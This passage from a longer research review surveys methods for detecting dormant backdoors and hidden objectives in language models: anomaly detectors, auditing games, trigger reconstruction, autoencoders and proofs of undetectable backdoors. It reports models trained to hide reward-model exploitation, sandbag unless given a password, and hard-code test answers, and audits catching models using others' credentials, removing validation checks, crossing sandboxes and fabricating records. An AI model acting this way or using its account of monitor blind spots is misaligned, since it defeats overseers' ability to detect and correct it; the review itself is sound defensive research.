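comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. This version looks for inputs that the model handles strangely, which may look perfectly innocent. A coding question dated 2024 is an unremarkable input, but the sleeper agent handles it in a way that it handles no question dated 2023.

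Christiano hoped that the method would expose a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and turns harmful once deployed. Such a model's answers depend on what it believes to be true during training, but on its strategy after deployment. If a monitor flagged the first strategic answer, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. He added that this might not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe.

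The proposal still lacks a definition of "explanation". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly deprioritized. The detectors that researchers can actually run replace the "reason" for an output with something measurable.

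### Distance from ordinary activations

The simplest detector measures how far a set of activations lies from the usual ones. Researchers run trusted inputs through the model, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and compute their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix lists how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new set of activations is

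$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Take a layer with only two activations, $x$ and $y$. Each averages 0 and has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 1.8\,xy}{0.19}$$

The point (3, 3) has a distance of about 3.1, and the point (1, −1) about 4.5. The second point is much closer to the average in straight-line distance, and neither of its values is unusual alone. It scores higher because the two activations almost never move in opposite directions.

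If a unit is inactive on every trusted input, its variance is 0 and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. If the constant is 0.01, a reading of 1 on the inactive unit adds $1/0.01 = 100$ to $D^2$, which raises the distance to at least 10. Another remedy is to keep only the directions in which the trusted activations vary, as Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did for one of their detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. This removes the inactive unit from the calculation, so the detector cannot respond at that layer when the unit activates. The choice of remedy can therefore determine whether the monitor detects a dormant structure at the layer where it first appears.

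Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty-rule cases among hard questions with unfamiliar names from both groups.

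The Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Results on arithmetic were often close to perfect. The detectors for Llama averaged 0.494 on questions about city populations and 0.528 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned to apply the faulty rules in both tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

One result supports Christiano's idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, so a monitor that read only the answers could not have told which one the model had used. However, the detector may have been reacting partly to the kind of name in the prompt, not only to the reasoning that followed.

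Johnston and colleagues also built a detector similar to the monitor imagined earlier for the toy network, which flags when a long-inactive unit fires. Their detector counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted inputs. It averaged 0.737 on Llama, and its results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so counting these features added almost no information.

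On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.936 when it could also learn from the whole pool of unlabelled test inputs. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report on the same project, also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring inputs one at a time. Batches help because the anomalies in them resemble one another. An event that happens once in a million interactions would have no similar anomalies in its batch, so the weaker single-input results are the relevant ones here.

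### Functional attribution

Activations may look ordinary even when the model has reached its answer in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore measure whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on trusted inputs.

They begin with a small trusted set, examples on which they believe the model works normally. They then generate many slightly altered versions of the model by taking noisy training steps that stay close to the original weights. For each version $w$ they record the loss $\ell$, a measure of error, on every trusted example $z_i$. They also record the loss on the new input $x$, using the original model's own answer $\hat{y}$ as the target because no correct answer is available. The score is the average correlation between these records:

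$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big]$$

A low score signals an anomaly. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. An alteration that damages its wing detection will raise the loss on all ordinary aeroplane pictures together. If the classifier labels one picture an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the loss on that picture will rise and fall independently of the others.

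The toy network shows why this can expose a dormant structure. On trusted inputs the hidden unit is silent, so changing its output weight $v$ has no effect on the loss. By Keenan and colleagues' approximation, the altered versions vary along a given direction in the weights with variance

$$\frac{1}{\beta\lambda + \gamma}$$

where $\lambda$ is how sharply the trusted loss curves in that direction and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the method. For $v$ the curvature is 0, so the variance takes its largest possible value, $1/\gamma$. When a triggering input arrives, its loss swings with $v$. If those swings are three times as large as the swings it shares with the trusted examples, the correlation falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{1+3^2}$, or about 0.32. The property that probably let the sleeper agents' backdoor survive safety training thus becomes a signal.

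The first language-model test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that replied with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. After 1,024 training examples, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.779 for Mahalanobis distance. A subtler backdoor acted when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance, at 0.554, while functional attribution scored 0.982. On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple trigger, functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992. Keenan and colleagues also warn that training can weaken the older detectors in general by reducing the separation between clean and triggered activations.

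The image results are less uniform. The researchers scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best single-input method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that fall may be due to the backdoor itself, since a backdoor that seldom works leaves a defence little to remove. Still, a flaw that came from a few stray training examples would resemble the 0.1% case more than the 5% case.

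Functional attribution also needs far more compute than calculating a distance, which takes a single pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation monitor with a low threshold as a first stage, then using their own method to confirm what it flags. For the software-engineer backdoor, though, a Mahalanobis first stage would probably flag triggered inputs at a rate not much higher than ordinary ones. Functional attribution, the better detector, would never be run on the triggered inputs that the first stage missed.

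Both methods score an input only after it arrives, so they can catch a dormant structure the first time it acts but give no earlier warning. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center similarly distinguished recognising an attack from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", without the triggering input. It expected recognising an attack to be radically easier.

### A reference model trained on ordinary text

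Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a method that does not need the exact trigger. They start with the suspect model and an "anchor", a public model they assume to be clean. The anchor can even come from a different model family, so the method does not require an earlier version of the suspect model.

The researchers run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. They then train the anchor to reproduce those activations, by minimising the squared difference across layers. The result is a reference model that imitates the suspect on ordinary text. Finally, they run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ. One version of the score, which usually separated the triggers better, sums over the layers $l$ the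 difference in direction:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

In the toy example, the suspect is network B and the procedure tries to build network A. The hidden unit is inactive on every matching prompt, so training never changes the anchor's value of $v$. If that value started at 0, the two networks agree on all 10,000 prompts and differ by 10 along $u$ when the trigger appears. The method works because of the same lack of input coverage that makes a fixed probe suite fail.

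To test it, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write a broad range of ordinary prompts, without telling it that any backdoor existed. They added a few groups of their own close to the triggers, making 518 groups of ten prompts. They expressed each group's score as a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A $z$ above about 1.6 puts a group in the top 5%.

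In eight models with backdoors, the triggers scored between 7 and 205. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and those prompts scored 204. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could notice both groups near the top of the list and guess what connected them. Another model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice prompts stood out at 12.7, so an auditor could notice something odd without knowing the password.

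This method doesn't need the exact trigger, but it does need an input close to it. It would not work on the toy unit, which still outputs exactly 0 at $w \cdot x = 4.9$, so an input that nearly triggers it looks like any other. The method depends on hidden computations becoming partly active before the full trigger is present. Haselhorst and colleagues found this in most cases but not all. For two of the four backdoors they trained themselves, prompts that narrowly missed the trigger scored only 0.5 and 0.9. The training data for those models included near misses as examples of normal behaviour, which may have sharpened the boundary. The researchers also would not expect to find an arbitrary password from ordinary prompts, since no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

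The method is meant for auditors, who can choose their prompts and read a ranked list. A live monitor could use the same score, but it would have to run every prompt through the reference model as well. It would also have to catch harm that develops only while the model writes its answer, and the score covers only the end of the prompt. Some backdoors that acted several tokens into the answer still showed up in the score.

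### Harm that runs through ordinary circuits

All these detectors assume that a harmful act involves some unusual computation. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German.

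Attention in each layer uses many *heads* that work in parallel. To find the heads that carried the trigger's effect, the researchers gave a model English text followed by a fake Latin phrase. They replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much this raised the probability of a continuation in the target language. They then looked for the heads that carry language in ordinary use by similarly comparing English and foreign-language text with no trigger.

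For each comparison, Lasnier and colleagues took two lists of the ten most influential heads and calculated their Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or between three and six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01. They conclude that the trigger works through components the model already uses to choose a language. If harmful backdoors from pretraining work in the same way, they argue, a search for out-of-distribution activations could miss them.

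This is a serious objection, but the experiment does not settle it, because the researchers did not run an anomaly detector on the models. Familiar parts can be active in an unfamiliar combination, like the point (1, −1) in the example above. Christiano already assumed in 2022 that honest and strategic answers would involve the same parts of the model, and he hoped a detector could still separate them. In Gaperon, the heads for French are active after English text and a Latin phrase. That combination is unusual, though a translation request might produce something similar.

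Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. The model processes the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers, so a detector there might respond before the signal reaches the heads that normally process language. Lasnier and colleagues instead suggest monitoring the heads already known to control a behaviour. That would help with behaviours somebody has thought to monitor, but it gives up the main attraction of anomaly detection, which is that it might catch behaviours nobody anticipated.

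The same finding would support general danger probes, which depend on harmful structures reusing directions the model already has. The more a danger relies on the model's ordinary mechanisms, the easier it should be to detect with a probe for those mechanisms and the harder to detect as an anomaly. Neither kind of detector is an obvious replacement for the other. Johnston and colleagues modelled a probe on Anthropic's defection probes and fitted it to common misconceptions. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, well below the anomaly detectors.

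It is not known whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits, as the language triggers do. Functional attribution and activation matching gave strong results on language-model backdoors, but researchers had added those backdoors after pretraining, which may have left a more distinct trace. Johnston and colleagues' models, the sandbagging model and Gaperon are also model organisms.

The one exception is Haselhorst and colleagues' test for political censorship in two released Chinese models, and it gave the weakest signal. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 but 0.85 in DeepSeek, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Even the Qwen result is ambiguous, because any two separately trained models differ in what they refuse to discuss.

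### Harmless novelty

A monitor that flags anything unusual will also flag harmless new behaviour. The Alignment Research Center raised this problem itself. Its proposed rule assumes that bad reasons, such as tampering with the cameras, account for less than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the cases in the training data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, so any set of reasons that covers at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the cases might be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new input if even one such set fails to explain it.

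Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, and suppose that three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the cases. The two common reasons together cover 99.5%, so they could be the only good ones. The rule therefore flags every input that depends on the rare reason, even if it is harmless. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% would stop the rule from flagging these inputs, but the developers could justify that only if they could guarantee that their training data contained almost no tampering.

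Reasons that never occurred in training are a worse problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault while the data were being collected, the camera shows the diamond for a new reason both when the model foils a robbery and when it fakes the picture. Christiano acknowledges that the detector might flag a creative defence as readily as it flags tampering.

The experiments suggest that this is a practical concern. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, their method placed the photographs far from every other kind of input. They reasonably present this as evidence that the method is general, but an unfamiliar photograph is not a danger. Suppose that one interaction in a thousand is harmless but unlike anything in the trusted record, and one in a million is dangerous. A detector that flagged only these two kinds would raise 1,000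 false alarms for every dangerous interaction it caught. That is fewer than the tens of thousands calculated for the deception probe, but it assumes that the detector never misses and never flags familiar activity.

Christiano replies that a system confined to familiar methods could still be very capable, so blocking novel ones might be acceptable. He adds that if the worry is a model turning against its developers, it may be enough to flag anything new and have someone examine it. He also proposes using several sensors to tell good novelty from bad. If the model foils the robbery, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. A detector could look for that common cause, but it would need a definition of "explanation", which the theory still lacks.

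Developers can reduce false alarms by updating the record of normal operation as new uses appear, but this is risky if a danger has become common by then. If the company with the refund-promising support assistant rebuilt its record from the latest month of conversations, the monitor would treat those promises as normal. Haselhorst and colleagues' method has the same limit. If a behaviour appears in the reference model's matching prompts, that model learns to reproduce it, and the difference between the two models disappears.

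## The view that dormant structures must be found before they act

Danger probes and anomaly detectors can detect a dangerous computation only once it runs. Supporters of a third view think that is too late for the dangers that matter most. If an agent with administrator rights deletes a hospital's patient records and their backups, an alarm ten seconds later cannot restore them. A monitor could in principle step in earlier, since the defection probes scored sleeper agents before they had written any code. But it would have to succeed the first time, at a threshold strict enough for everyday use. With recall like the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues measured, it would miss the first harmful act more often than not.

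Before release, developers can search for a dormant structure as often as they like. An attempt that triggers the structure in a sealed test environment does no harm, and a failed attempt uses only compute. A successful attempt also gives developers a verified example of the danger. They can fit a probe to it, and the probe may need only one to three such examples. OpenAI points out that they can also test whether their other safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour.

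A silent structure is still in the weights, so there is something to search for. In the toy network, the highest sampled input reached $w \cdot x = 4.1$, and the hidden unit fires above 5. A tester who can read $w$ doesn't have to wait for a lucky input. Adding $t$ times $w$ to the numbers that reach the unit gives

$$w \cdot (x + t\,w) = w \cdot x + t\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

If $w$ has length 1, setting $t$ to 1.9 raises 4.1 to 6. The unit then outputs 1, which shifts network B's activations by 10 and leaves network A's unchanged. The tester can now tell the two networks apart without knowing the trigger. This is much harder in a language model, because earlier layers produce $x$ and there may be no prompt that yields the altered $x$. There are also thousands of silent units to try, and a large effect on the activations may not be harmful. Practical searches rely on prompts, readings of the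 activations, or comparisons with another version of the model.

### Auditors that adapt

OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with AI auditors, which use considerable compute to look for failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to risk in deployment. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes the model's response, and uses that response to plan its next attempt.

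An auditor that adapts its tests can need far fewer attempts. Only one ordinary request in ten million names the discontinued database library that triggers the coding assistant's insecure code, but an auditor that varies the library could work through a list of 500 in 500 attempts. But the auditor has to think of varying the library, and if the assistant behaves perfectly with the first 499, its responses give the auditor no reason to keep going.

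OpenAI reports that its audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI adds a new fixed test. These failures are serious, but they look like a general tendency to get past obstacles, which many different tasks could bring out, so catching them is weaker evidence that auditors can find a structure with one narrow trigger. OpenAI has not published detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the auditors miss.

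### The auditing game

Measuring what an audit misses requires a model with a known flaw and auditors who don't know what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such a test at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The flaw was a tendency to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, which imitate human ratings and supply the scores in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

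The model went on to exploit the other five biases and new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Four teams then investigated it.

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden aim | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | A catalogue of odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 |
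| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forcing the first words of the model's answers, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts (0.01%) in a training sample, and this led to their success. Marks and colleagues later took the sentence Team 1 had used as a prompt and entered it into an ordinary semantic search, which did not use the audited model. One of the documents ranked 20th in the results, so Team 1's success is weaker evidence for reading the model's internals than it first appeared.

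The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage in other cases. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, searching for similar training texts usually missed the invented documents, but one of the active features was for reward-model bias. Without those documents in the training data, the audit would probably have been much harder. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some of these techniques might fail on a flaw that arises from more diffuse influences in training.

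The hidden aim was also far from dormant. In 100 generic chats, two features for reward-model bias were active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Almost any test input would have activated them, so input coverage was easy in this game. The hard part was detector coverage, because the auditors had to recognise these features among a million.

### Behaviours that depend on context

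In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. Others, such as a bias towards Russian interests in policy discussions, depend on context. The researchers taught the models each behaviour using either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method.

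The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour. With conversation alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. This tool used a second language model to write varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

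Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Across all tools, the agent's success rate averaged 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy method, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter one. In the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

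In one of the behaviours, which comes close to a dormant structure, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through conversation, and none of the five tools that work on activations helped. Three of those tools read activations recorded on 50 generic prompts. If nobody in those prompts mentioned working at Anthropic, the computation behind the favouritism may well have been inactive in every recording, so this looks like the same gap in input coverage that limits a fixed probe suite.

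Prompting worked where reading activations had failed. The agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was in effect the trigger for the behaviour. With that hint, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder secrecy training. The model had learned who appeared in its training conversations and reproduced them when asked to play the user.

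Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents can miss a behavior even when a tool surfaces evidence of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

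### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) systematically uses this kind of leakage. A backdoored model may have memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract those examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings as candidate triggers by how they affect the model's output probabilities and attention. It needs no retraining and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

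On models with a backdoor for insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases, even though it started with no clue to the trigger. Its main limitation is that it looks for a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on their Harry Potter backdoor, which has no fixed trigger phrase. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. Their own activation-matching score ranked this text second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

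At a rate of one in 512, an auditor who drew 10,000 samples would get about 20 relevant ones. Noticing these is harder than collecting them, because a clean model also mentions Harry Potter now and then. In the auditing game, 12 of 500 texts that the model wrote without a prompt revealed its knowledge of reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues report that Team 3 tried this technique and got a few such texts but overlooked the mentions.

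The search may not have to find the original trigger exactly. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that were not used to plant the backdoors also set off harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A search is more likely to find a backdoor like this than one that responds only to an exact string. But training on near misses may reduce the range of inputs that activate a backdoor, as it seems to have done for two that Haselhorst and colleagues made.

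Developers may also be able to weaken a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations directly to produce bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This resembles pushing the toy unit past its firing point by changing $x$ instead of the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the method improves backdoor removal in the models tested so far.

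### Reading activations without a list of dangers

A sparse autoencoder lets an auditor look through whatever features are active instead of choosing a property in advance. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on one of its Claude models, with dictionaries (lists of features) of up to 34 million features. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it.

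A simple model shows why. Training favours the features that most reduce the total reconstruction error, and a feature for a common concept has more chances to do so. Suppose that a dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common concepts, and that the $k$-th most common one occurs with frequency $c/k$. The rarest concept covered then has frequency $f = c/N$, so

$$N = \frac{c}{f}$$

With $c = 0.1$, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens needs a dictionary of 100,000 features, and one that occurs once in a billion needs 100 million. A structure that never acts on the training text has frequency $f = 0$, so no dictionary is large enough to include it.

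Later work has found gaps of this kind in practice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of the auditing-game model, in which auditing agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on data that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them.

Feature dictionaries work well once an auditor has examples of triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless language-switching backdoors, like those in Gaperon, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Dictionary features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but turning up certain other features produced French or German without any trigger. An auditor could therefore activate a dormant structure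 by adjusting features instead of guessing prompts. But the researchers found the relevant features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor could not do for an unknown backdoor.

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, replace the dictionary with ordinary prose. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. The researchers train both to minimise the average error

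$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Training rewards informative descriptions because a description that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction. The formula doesn't require descriptions to be readable, so the researchers make them readable by first training both copies on plain-English summaries. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

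The method helped explain a flaw that nobody had planted. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these conversations, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. However, the researchers knew which conversations to read because the flaw had already appeared.

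They also repeated the audit of Anthropic's reward-model organism without access to its training data. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. The natural language autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think its training drew out information already in the audited model's weights, since the verbaliser starts as a copy of that model.

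That inheritance might help with a dormant structure. Networks A and B produce identical activations on ordinary inputs, but a verbaliser copied from B would contain the weight of 10, so in principle it could reveal something that the activation alone does not contain. But training rewards it only for describing activations from the training text, where the unit is inactive. The inheritance also makes the descriptions harder to trust, because an auditor cannot tell which statements come from the activation and which from the copy's own inferences.

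Many of the statements are wrong. The Decoder gives an accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. The researchers trust themes more when they recur over several tokens. The descriptions also depend on which layer is read. When the researchers read the reward-model organism two-thirds of the way through its layers, the descriptions often named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

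Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full this way. They also raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor cannot put its trigger into words, even where other methods can detect it.

### What training leaves behind

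Developers who have kept an earlier version of a model can check what later training changed. In the toy example, suppose A is the earlier version and B the later one. Subtracting A's weights from B's shows that $v$ went from 0 to 10 and that nothing else changed. The unit's input weights $w$ then show what would make it fire. The comparison needs no triggering input, so it can reveal the change in weights even when the structure is completely dormant.

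In a real model, one round of training may change billions of weights, nearly all for legitimate reasons, and the changes are not labelled by purpose. Researchers have trained models to predict how a small set of added weights will change another model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such methods learn from labelled examples, so they must generalise to detect flaws unlike those in the examples. Marks and colleagues briefly tried tracking how a dictionary's features changed between training stages of the auditing-game model, and found it ineffective. Comparing versions also requires an earlier version without the flaw, which does not exist if the flaw entered during pretraining. The reference model that Haselhorst and colleagues train is one substitute.

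Comparing activations is easier than interpreting weights, although it ought to reveal nothing about a structure that stays silent. Yet Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found clear traces on text that had nothing to do with the training. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after *finetuning*, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

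$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big]$$

They then looked up which words the model associates with this difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the finetuned model answered unrelated questions. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

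The researchers tested 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent with these readings and five prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent without the readings, even with 50 prompts. The trace remained readable when the earlier version was the original model before chat training, so developers might not need a copy from just before the flaw appeared.

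Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by shifting all its activations towards cakes, whatever the input. In the toy network's terms, the later version would add a constant vector $m$ as well as the conditional effect of the hidden unit:

$$\Delta h(x) = m + 10\,a(x)\,u$$

On ordinary text, $a(x)$ is 0, so the average difference is $m$. The method therefore detects a by-product of the training, not the dormant structure itself. For example, it may reveal that the model was trained on database code, but not that one library triggers a security hole.

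When other text is mixed into the training data, the constant shift raises the error on the unrelated examples, but the conditional effect does not. Training should therefore shrink $m$ and keep the hidden unit, the combination hardest to find. The experiments mostly fit this account. Removing the shift made all three tested models worse on their finetuning data and two of them better on ordinary text.

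Adding even one unrelated text for every ten finetuning documents weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average score exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but this loss was much smaller for the other two models, which could still learn much of the content while the trace faded.

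In AuditBench, similarly, the models trained on sample conversations, half of them ordinary, were harder to audit than those trained only on documents about the hidden behaviour. The two groups differed in other ways too, so mixing in ordinary conversations may be only part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour emerges more diffusely.

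A dormant structure is thus much easier to read when its training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, they found few traces or none. They were looking for the overall purpose of the training, so the experiment did not directly test whether one rare flaw within it would be visible. But a small flaw learned alongside thousands of other things should leave an even fainter mark on unrelated text than the training as a whole. The flawed model's weights would still differ from those of a clean model, but nobody has shown that an auditor can find such a difference without an example of the behaviour or some idea of where to look.

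## The view that no internal check can rule out a hidden structure

On the most sceptical of the four views, some hidden structures are undetectable, even to an auditor with the weights, the training data and every tool that anyone could run. Failed audits of model organisms cannot establish this, because a better tool might later succeed. The best support for the view is a mathematical proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible test reveals.

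In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the model on sample applications, but it would almost certainly never hit on an altered one by chance.

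Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor can therefore count as undetectable even if a test could find it in principle, provided the test would take longer than anyone could wait.

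### Tests that use only inputs and outputs

The more general theorem concerns a tester who can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. It applies to any classifier, whatever the training method, and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The existence of one-way functions is unproven, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

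The proof relies on digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. A tester without the key therefore can't feasibly produce a trigger that works like a signature. If the trigger contained a 128-bit code, there would be about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, and a tester trying a billion per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

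This limits auditors who can only converse with a model, but it also affects those who can read its weights. In the toy network, a tester who knew the silent unit's input weights could use them to make the unit fire. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some models can be backdoored so that no efficient search, even with a complete description of the backdoored model, will find an input on which it behaves differently from the original. Developers therefore cannot count on triggering every dormant structure in a sealed test environment before release.

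However, an auditor might find the backdoor without finding its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor who understood the network well enough might notice a component that doesn't belong in a loan model.

### Tests that use the weights

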